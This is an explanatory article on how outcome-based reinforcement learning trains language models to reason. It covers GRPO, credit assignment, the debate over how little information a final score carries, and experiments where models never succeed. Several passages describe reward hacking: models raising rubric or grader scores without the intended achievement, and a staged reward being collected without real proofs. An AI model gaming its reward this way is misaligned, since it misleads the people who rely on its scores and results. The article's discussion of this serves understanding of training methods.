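# How far reinforcement learning can improve a model from final outcomes and vague goals

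## What is outcome-based reinforcement learning, and in what ways can a goal be vague?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and a training algorithm changes the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the end result. A language model that writes forty pages of working on a mathematics problem, for example, is scored only on its final answer. Developers now use this kind of training to build models that work at length through problems in mathematics, programming and science before they answer. If a single score at the end is enough for that, a developer might hope to state a goal, even a vague one, and let the model practise until it achieves it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on what "vague" means, because goals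 can be vague in quite different ways.

### From predicting text to earning a score

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the actual next token more probable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports using 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had no specific practice at completing tasks. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good responses until it produces similar responses. Reinforcement learning normally follows.

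*The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, explains that a reinforcement learning task comes with a way to score the model's attempt, rather than an answer to copy as in fine-tuning. The post's example, extracting facts from press releases, is simple enough to explain the other terms. For example, given a release about two police raids in one province and eleven arrests, the model must return the places, dates and numbers in a fixed format.

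The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next step, given everything that has happened so far. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the finished record, is a rollout (some authors write "episode" or "trajectory"). During a rollout, the policy might reread a paragraph, call a tool that checks the format, correct a field and stop. It picks each step at random according to its probabilities, so ten rollouts on the same release can end in ten different records. Training relies on some of those records being better than others. The tasks, the tools and the scoring together make up the environment.

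If a person has already extracted the facts from this release by hand, a short program can score the model's record by comparing it with theirs, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program is a verifier, and the number it returns is an outcome reward. A process reward would score steps within the rollout, with, for example, a point for finding the right paragraph and a deduction for taking the number of arrests from the wrong raid. To give process rewards, the developer needs a way to judge each step, which can be much harder than checking whether the final record is correct.

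It is easy to confuse the number of checks in a reward with the moment at which they happen. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* suggests several checks for the press-release task: the record should be in valid format, its fields should match the reference, and it should contain no province that the release never mentions. A developer can weight these and add them up, and the sum is still an outcome reward, because the program computes it once, on the finished record. Much larger tasks work the same way. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains models to write research reports, and scores each report by

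reward = 0.5 × written criteria + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search.

The first term is a weighted average over many criteria, each of which a second language model scores from 0 to 4. The policy receives only one number per report, so a reward of 0.6 doesn't show which paragraph lowered the score.

The training algorithm then makes the steps of the better rollouts more probable, most often by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of one task with their own average. Where a verifier supplies the reward, the usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes down its aim, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

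average of verify(y, y\*) − β × KL(policy, reference model).

Here y is the model's response, y\* is the correct answer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of an earlier copy of the model. The constant β sets how strongly this drift is penalized, though some developers leave out the KL term. The expression has no term for the individual steps in a response.

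### Three kinds of vagueness

A goal can be exact and still give the learner very little information. For example, a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, so a failed attempt of three hundred lines scores zero whether one line is wrong or all of them are. This is a coarse outcome, meaning that an exact test returns a single score for the whole attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the domains where such tests exist, including mathematics (proof assistants such as Lean), code (unit tests), factual questions (database lookup) and games (a win or a loss). Even an exact test can miss errors, since a program can pass a weak set of unit tests and still be wrong.

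A coarse outcome reward can give a model little to learn from at the start of training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an example in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that a program meets its specification. The untrained policy averaged a reward of 0.022 on held-out tasks, so almost none of its attempts earned a meaningful score. After training, the final checkpoint averaged 0.752 on training rollouts and 0.539 on held-out tasks, although the held-out average had been higher earlier in the run. The experimenters warn that a higher reward does not by itself establish a better ability to verify programs. They gave the reward in stages, and a policy might collect the early parts without proving much.

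When an outcome has to be judged, the main problem becomes the accuracy of the feedback rather than its amount. Suppose a patient asks whether she can stop taking a medicine that makes her dizzy. Doctors would largely agree on which of two answers serves her better, but no program can compute that verdict. A person or another language model has to grade the answer, perhaps using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. The grade is then an estimate of what people wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric scores "remain proxy objectives", because training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the grader applies it, which is not the same as giving the good answer the rubric's author had in mind. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the achievement it was meant to measure. A single answer can also have some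 parts that can be checked exactly and others that must be judged. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates verifiable criteria from fuzzy ones within the same rubric. In the patient's case, the maximum daily dose would be verifiable and the tone of the advice would be fuzzy.

Success is even harder to score when the goal is open-ended, because nobody can fix the criteria before the work is done. If the instruction is "Produce a worthwhile research finding", specifying in advance what the finding must establish would require doing much of the research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, discusses their training under the heading "When the Reward Is Harder to Verify Than the Task". It calls for a reward that passes at least two tests: the work recorded in the log must really have happened, and the evidence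 must be sound and current. A reward computed from an old stored copy of the web, for instance, reinforces confident retrieval of outdated facts. Both tests are useful, but an agent could satisfy them and still deliver a true, well-documented finding that nobody had any use for.

Tasks based on the press releases can illustrate all three. "Return the places and numbers" has a coarse outcome, provided someone has made the reference records. "Summarise this release fairly for a newspaper editor" has a judged outcome. "Find something in five years of these releases that deserves a story" is open-ended, and a developer who tried to turn it into a checklist would soon be training the model to satisfy the checklist rather than to find a good story.

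### How outcome rewards became the usual choice for reasoning

Many specialists were surprised that training with a single score at the end of each attempt succeeded. According to *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, people in the field had seen process reward models, which score intermediate steps, as the most promising route for mathematics and code, but simpler methods worked better.

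OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model produced by the new training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published that September, reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make productive use of a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answer. On the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not explain how it computed the reward. Within days, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company had published little about the training, and reported that observers suspected it involved step-by-step examples produced by people. The results are therefore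 good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve long reasoning, but we can learn little from them about the effect of outcome scores alone.

That evidence came in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described the training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The important experiment was training a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. Each training step used 32 questions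 with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. As training went on, the model wrote longer responses and more often rechecked its work and tried alternative approaches, though this training included no examples of these habits. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning.

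DeepSeek scored so sparingly partly because the team had found that learned reward models, whether they judged outcomes or steps, led to reward hacking in long training runs. Retraining these models also took extra computation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from the original report, adds that an early trial of process rewards failed because the team could neither clearly define a step in general reasoning nor reliably judge whether a step was correct.

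R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly outside the kinds of task on which it had trained. DeepSeek therefore built the full R1 in stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes these as alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, with only rule-based rewards in the earlier reinforcement stage and learned models of human preference added in the later one. Training against an exact test had already given R1-Zero most of R1's mathematical ability, but rather little of what people like in an answer. From R1-Zero to R1, the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers users would prefer, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

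Guo and colleagues also trained for much longer with rule-based checks than with preference rewards. R1-Zero trained with its rule-based checks for 10,400 steps, while the last reinforcement learning stage of R1 used preference rewards for only 400, because more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, where they could not build a reliable reward, they used human-made training data and a short period of reinforcement learning. They call scaling pure reinforcement learning to such tasks "an open challenge".

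### What "self-improvement" means

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's progress as "self-evolution", which is fair in one respect, because the model trained on its own attempts and nobody wrote solutions for it to imitate. In this sense of self-improvement, the goal and the score may still come entirely from people, as they did here. People collected the questions, supplied the correct answers and the test cases for the code, and decided what response format to reward. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, none of which the model produced.

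R1-Zero started from a base model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen a significant volume of written reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says that it did not include these on purpose. Describing the model's whole training as "pure" reinforcement learning is therefore misleading, because the term fits only the last phase.

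The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has other uses. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a cycle that connects a model's reasoning, its actions and its interaction with other models. Elsewhere it often refers to AI systems that do AI research, designing experiments or writing the training code for their successors. That is separate from improving through practice. A model can get better at extracting facts from press releases by practising on them without contributing to the design of the next model, and a system that does contribute may owe its skill to quite different training. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* asks the narrower question of whether practice and a loosely defined outcome are enough, as if a school could set the year's goals and then just urge its pupils to try harder. The post's author suspects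 that something more is needed.

### What developers use in 2026

Outcome rewards are still central to the technical reports that developers published in 2026, though "verifiable" is now used somewhat more loosely. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model for coding and long tasks, describes "binary outcome rewards" for mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. These rewards come from "judge models or evaluation systems" chosen for each domain, so in some cases another model's judgment may replace the kind of rule used for R1-Zero. For agents that take many actions, the same developers built more than 10,000 verifiable software engineering environments. For general conversation, they combine fixed rules with two kinds of learned grader, because rules cover too little, one kind of grader is easy to exploit and the other gives inconsistent scores.

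The training system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) grades each rollout with a rule, a rubric or both, depending on the task. If the rule fails to run, a language model judges the rollout instead. In the paper's experiments, every result is either 0 or 1.

However, outcome scores are no longer the only signal in the later stages. *DeepSeek-V4* still trains specialist models with GRPO and domain-specific rewards, but it replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns from how a teacher model would have continued them. *GLM-5* ends its training similarly, with its own earlier checkpoints as teachers. Distillation gives feedback on each token, which is far denser than a final score, although the teachers learned much of what they pass on through reinforcement learning.

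Outsiders can check only part of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that developers of released research agents typically publish the policy and the training data, but no version of the reward that others can run.

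## How can one score at the end teach a long chain of steps?

R1-Zero began to recheck its work more often during training, although it was never directly rewarded for rechecking. The training algorithm applies each rollout's final score to every token in that rollout, without identifying which steps helped. It depends on helpful steps appearing more often in successful rollouts, over a great many rollouts.

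### The policy gradient

Researchers call the basic rule the policy gradient. After each attempt, the algorithm changes the weights so that every token the policy chose becomes more probable in the place where it chose it, by an amount proportional to the score. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

∇J = average over rollouts y of [ R(y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

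J is the average reward the policy earns, x is the prompt, R(y) is the score of rollout y, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability the policy gave to the token it wrote at position t. The gradient, ∇, is the direction to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest.

The average reward is the sum, over every possible rollout y, of its probability π(y) times its score R(y). Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the scores, so the gradient of that sum is Σ ∇π(y) × R(y). There are too many possible rollouts to list, but ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, so the gradient is also the average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y) over rollouts the policy produces. A developer can estimate that average by sampling a few rollouts. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. R(y) multiplies the gradient of that entire sum, so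 every token gets the same score.

The expression does not include the gradient of R, so a verifier can be any program that returns a number, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker, even though nobody could say how a tiny change in the model's weights would change the score. Supervised fine-tuning uses almost the same expression, except that the text comes from a dataset instead of the policy and every example in effect scores 1.

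### A group of eight rollouts

With scores of 0 and 1, the plain rule learns only from successes, since a failure multiplies everything by zero. It works better if the algorithm first subtracts what the policy usually scores on the task, so that a below-average attempt pushes its tokens down. (Subtracting a constant doesn't bias the result, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own rollouts.)

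An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict the expected score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the critic is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout's score with the scores of other rollouts on the same task.

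Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that neither 3 nor 5 divides. The answer is 533. A common mistake is to subtract the 333 multiples of 3 and the 200 multiples of 5 and stop at 467, forgetting that this removes the 66 multiples of 15 twice. The policy writes eight rollouts, of which two end in 533 and six in something else. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

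The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm applies +1.73 to every token of the two correct rollouts and −0.58 to every token of the six wrong ones.

The eight advantages add up to zero. If all eight rollouts open with the same words, the two upward pushes on those words cancel the six downward ones, so those words contribute nothing to the update. Only the parts where the rollouts differ can change the policy. If all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

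Two further details limit how far one group can move the policy. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the quantity that the algorithm maximises for each token as

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. With ε = 0.2, say, a token in a correct rollout that started at a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more once it has reached 0.12. In a wrong rollout, the downward push stops at 0.08. This is a limit on the incentive rather than on the probability, which updates from other tokens can still move. DeepSeek's version also subtracts the KL penalty.

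*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* also divides each rollout's total by its length, so a token in a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the push of one in a wrong rollout of 1,000. The pushes on opening words that rollouts share also no longer cancel exactly. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) omits this division. Two teams that report using GRPO may therefore penalize long wrong rollouts quite differently.

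The ratio ρ also matters because the derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the policy being trained, but in practice one program often generates the rollouts while another computes the updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on a machine learning researcher's blog, reports that numerical differences between the two programs can make training collapse, even if the differences are too small to affect the quality of the text.

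### How a step that nobody scored gets credit

Some of the rollouts on the counting problem might include a check. For example, the model tries its method on the numbers from 1 to 15, where it can list the eight right answers by hand, and discovers that the careless method gives seven. Suppose rollouts with a check like this succeed 40% of the time, the others succeed 20% of the time, and the policy checks in half of its rollouts. The overall success rate is 30%, so in a large group a correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.53 and a wrong one about −0.65. The average for a rollout that checks is then

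0.4 × 1.53 − 0.6 × 0.65 ≈ +0.22

and for a rollout that doesn't, it is −0.22. The policy will therefore come to check more often, although the verifier has looked only at final answers.

In a single group, luck can easily hide the benefit of checking. If four of eight rollouts check and four don't, the ones that check get more right answers about 60% of the time and tie with the others about 25% of the time. In the remaining 15%, they do worse, so the update makes checking less likely. Over a hundred such groups, though, there should be about 160 successes with checking and 80 without, a gap more than six times the typical random variation. R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts in every step, which would be enough to detect a habit this useful if it helped equally on all the questions.

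Useless steps get credit the same way. One of the two correct rollouts may have spent four hundred tokens listing numbers one by one before switching to the right method. Each of those tokens gets +1.73, just like the tokens that solved the problem. If starting a list has no effect on success, then over many groups a quarter of the rollouts with such a list will be correct and three quarters wrong, so their average credit is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, or about zero. The noise in that average shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. In Morris and colleagues' description, the part of the text that correlates with reward accumulates while unrelated variation cancels.

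But training on the final score reinforces whatever correlates with success, which can include a pointless habit that usually accompanies a useful one. If the model tends to write "Hmm" just before it checks its work, training will make both more frequent. More samples of the same kind won't remove the "Hmm", because separating the two effects requires enough rollouts in which one habit appears without the other.

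This need for repetition limits where the method can work. In the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from identical starting points. Coding qualifies because a thousand agents can each have their own copy of the same software project. Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to practise on its real checkout page, and Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why progress in operating ordinary computer programs has been slower. Developers also can't rerun an election campaign or a court case many times to find out which move won it.

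### How much a pass or a fail can carry

A model learns from a pass/fail reward through differences between rollouts, so it learns little from a task on which nearly all rollouts get the same result. If p is the success rate, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. Xia and colleagues show that a group of rollouts is also most likely to contain both successes and failures when p = 0.5.

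Information theory gives a similar result. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expected result tells the learner less, and the most that one pass/fail score can carry on average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table shows this limit alongside the variance. The last column is the advantage GRPO assigns to a correct rollout when the group is large enough that its share of correct rollouts is close to the success rate.

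| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Most information per rollout | Advantage of a correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | +1.0 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.81 bits | +1.7 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.08 bits | +9.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.011 bits | +31.6 |

The group of eight rollouts on the counting problem could therefore supply about 6.5 bits in total. At a success rate of 0.1%, a single bit would take about ninety rollouts on average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a very large weight in GRPO, which is reasonable if the success came from a new idea. But it amplifies every accidental step in that rollout by the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than they use for other methods, because its advantages depend entirely on comparisons within the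 group.

### The objection from inefficiency

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, criticized learning from a single final score in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his example, a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets the right answer three times. The algorithm then reinforces everything in those three attempts, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which the algorithm spreads over the whole attempt. He called reinforcement learning "terrible", but said everything before it was much worse because earlier methods only imitated people. Reinforcement learning can improve on a person's solutions and find some that no person would have thought of.

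In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model is shown the right token after each prediction. Choosing one of about 100,000 possible tokens takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, the information from one final score is spread over the whole attempt. Ord assumes at least 10,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt for models of the o1 generation, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes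 that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

The same arithmetic makes R1-Zero's results look very odd. Its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. The scores on R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts contained at most 5.3 million bits, about eight million times fewer, yet training on them raised its AIME score fivefold.

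Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may absorb much less in either kind of training. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use. He suspects that having so little information per attempt makes the improvement narrower, with models improving greatly on the tasks their developers chose and much less on everything else. This hypothesis is plausible, but the count of bits doesn't establish it.

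Researchers also disagree about how quickly the returns diminish. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more when the model is answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Either way, diminishing returns at the frontier would not explain why the early gains were so large.

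### Why a few bits may be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* proposes an explanation for the early gains. It accepts the bit count that Ord and Patel use, but argues that most of the bits in pretraining help the model predict words that have no bearing on whether it solves a given problem. The single bit at the end of a rollout concerns only what the developer wants. The essay cites gains after as few as ten training steps, which it considers basically impossible in pretraining.

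The final score measures only whether the model succeeded, so all of it is relevant to the task, but assigning credit to particular tokens is mostly guesswork. This is why Karpathy can call the outcome signal noise and this essay can call it all signal without contradiction. Repetition can correct the guesswork, but more samples of next-word prediction would still measure only how well the model predicts text.

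The essay's best argument compares the policy gradient with fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, so it should work better if the number of bits were what mattered, but the essay reports that it works less well. The essay cites no experiment for this, and its author labels the whole piece speculative.

Firmer evidence comes from experiments that restrict how much a model can change. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Even the smallest version of LoRA, with about 3 million trainable weights, reached the same peak performance as training all eight billion original weights. They had expected this because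 about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each can supply at most 320,000 bits, which 3 million weights can easily store. On large supervised datasets, small versions of LoRA ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, now recommends small LoRA sizes for reinforcement learning on these grounds.

Still, 3 million weights can store far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment shows only that the change fits into a fairly small space. Morris and colleagues trained as few as one number, though their headline result uses 13. Each number shifts many of the model's weights at once along directions fixed in advance. At 16 bits per number, the update takes 26 bytes, about the size of a short sentence. Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level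 word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

The model could receive at most 90,000 bits from training (7,500 problems, four rollouts each, three passes), and 208 bits were enough to record what it needed from them. In a separate run on harder problems, adjusting just 13 numbers also raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when the whole model was trained. Fine-tuning on written solutions needed updates a hundred to a thousand times larger to match reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation is that a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store all of them, while the reward separates the useful features from the rest.

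These results depend a good deal on the model. Qwen's developers had already trained it on data that improve its mathematics, so Thinking Machines Lab preferred Llama for its main tests. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, and that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama for the same performance. They suggest the knowledge was already in the model and training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. They warn that their findings cover only mathematics, and that fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, rather than on other people's, might behave differently.

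If so, outcome rewards work well when the policy is already close to the desired behaviour but provide little information when it is far away. Suppose a model with random weights has to learn language by guessing the next token from 100,000 options. Showing it the right token would give it almost 17 bits of information, while telling it only whether its guess was right would give it about 0.0002 bits, because it would be wrong nearly every time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees with Patel that pretraining must first bring the success rate up to a useful level. It adds that developers increasingly add a stage of "mid-training", on text that resembles the behaviour they want, before reinforcement learning.

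At OpenAI, years before language models were good enough, Karpathy worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without this preparation, it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for it to learn. He told Patel that people now successfully train agents for the same kind of work, but they start from a language model.

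## What happens when the learner never succeeds?

A capable language model can end up like Karpathy's early web agent if the task is hard enough. Every attempt then gets the same score, so the scores don't distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. In a direct test, more sophisticated ways of assigning credit didn't help, but practice on easier versions of the task did.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

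When all eight rollouts on the counting problem fail, every advantage is zero, even for a rollout whose only mistake was in the last subtraction. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks like this "zero-variance prompts", a term that also includes tasks where every rollout succeeds.

Other terms in the training objective can still change the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which 512 rollouts from a small model had either all succeeded or all failed. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the model close to where it started. A format reward like R1-Zero's could also score some wrong answers in a group higher than others, but the model would learn only formatting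 from the difference.

If the success rate is p, the chance that a group of n rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three group sizes.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no successes, and the model learns nothing from them. Such groups are common even on ordinary training sets. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that its base policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems (about 15%) from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that performance was lower where more problems had only failures, with a correlation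 of −0.86. This doesn't establish that the wasted groups caused the lower performance, because a weaker model fails on more problems anyway.

Eight failures also don't prove that the policy can't solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time. The policy will fail it eight times in a row about two times in three, but will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Sampling larger groups can therefore produce a success on some problems where smaller groups produce none. But a policy that solves a problem with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed once, so the number of attempts needed rises quickly as problems get harder. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) selected problems that its model had failed 64 times in a row, and found that running GRPO directly on them brought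 little or no improvement.

### How errors compound over a long task

A model can be fairly good at every step of a long task and still almost never finish it. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, a single wrong step ruins the result, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It succeeds in 0.8²⁰ of its attempts, or 1.2%. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If attempts are made in groups of eight, about one group in eleven would contain a success at 80% per step, compared with about one in 131,000 at 50%. At 95% per step, the success rate would be 36%, which is high enough for training to work well.

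*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes this calculation as the textbook picture. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more mistakes because its earlier ones remain in the text it is continuing. The researchers read failed attempts on three tests of AI agents and estimated that something similar had happened in about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. They warn that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a model that rechecks its work, as R1-Zero learned to do, can recover from a wrong step.

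In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a base model that chooses evenly among roughly d options at every step. Its chance of producing a correct chain of ℓ steps is proportional to 1/d^(ℓ+1), so with ten options, each additional step makes success ten times rarer. They prove that when the model trains only on the full-length task, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the task's length.

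Their analysis also explains why easier tasks could help so much. Suppose the task divides into L stages, and the model needs C samples to learn each stage once it has mastered the one before. Learning the stages in order takes L × C samples, while learning the whole task at once takes C^L. With six stages and ten samples per stage, that is 60 samples against a million. The reduction depends on each stage being only a little harder than the last. The model must also learn something on the easy stages that it can use on the hard ones, which doesn't always happen.

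### A search task that four algorithms couldn't learn

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a task at which the model never succeeded, finding a route through a star graph. A star graph is a network in which several branches run outward from a central point. Every point has an arbitrary number. The model receives a jumbled list of the links, the number of the central point and the number at the tip of one branch, and must write out the route between those two points. On a small graph, the answer might be "97, 81, 252". A person could simply trace the links back from the tip, since the centre is the only point with a choice of branches.

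The task requires no outside knowledge, and an experimenter can make it harder by adding branches or lengthening them. The hard version had ten branches, with ten points on each route. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. If it had picked a branch at random and followed each of the nine links correctly 60% of the time, it would have found the right route about once in a thousand attempts.

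Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model with four algorithms. The simplest was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As expected, the model learned nothing with it, because every advantage was zero.

VinePPO credits each step in an attempt with the change in success rate from before the step to after it. To measure that change, it has the policy finish the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. On the hard graphs, all of these continuations failed too, so the success rate was zero before and after every step and no step received any credit.

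Rewarding Progress works similarly but uses a different model, called a prover, to finish the attempts. A prover derived from the base model failed just as the policy did. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero credit to about 50% and 60% of the steps, but the policy still never solved a hard graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the policy. Even if a much stronger model can finish from a given step, that step may not help the policy.

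Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the policy for getting at least one success in several attempts, which should encourage variety, but it also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh examined it on smaller graphs and found that it pushed the model so strongly away from the text of failed attempts that the model ended up repeating the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this but didn't produce any successes. Unlike Dr. GRPO, this algorithm did change the model, but the changes weren't useful.

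Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of these implementations themselves, so they checked that the algorithms worked on an easier task. On graphs with three short branches, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time, all four algorithms learned to solve the task. VinePPO took fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, so finer credit assignment did speed up learning when the policy sometimes succeeded. They also trained the two slowest algorithms for about five times as long on the hard graphs, but neither succeeded.

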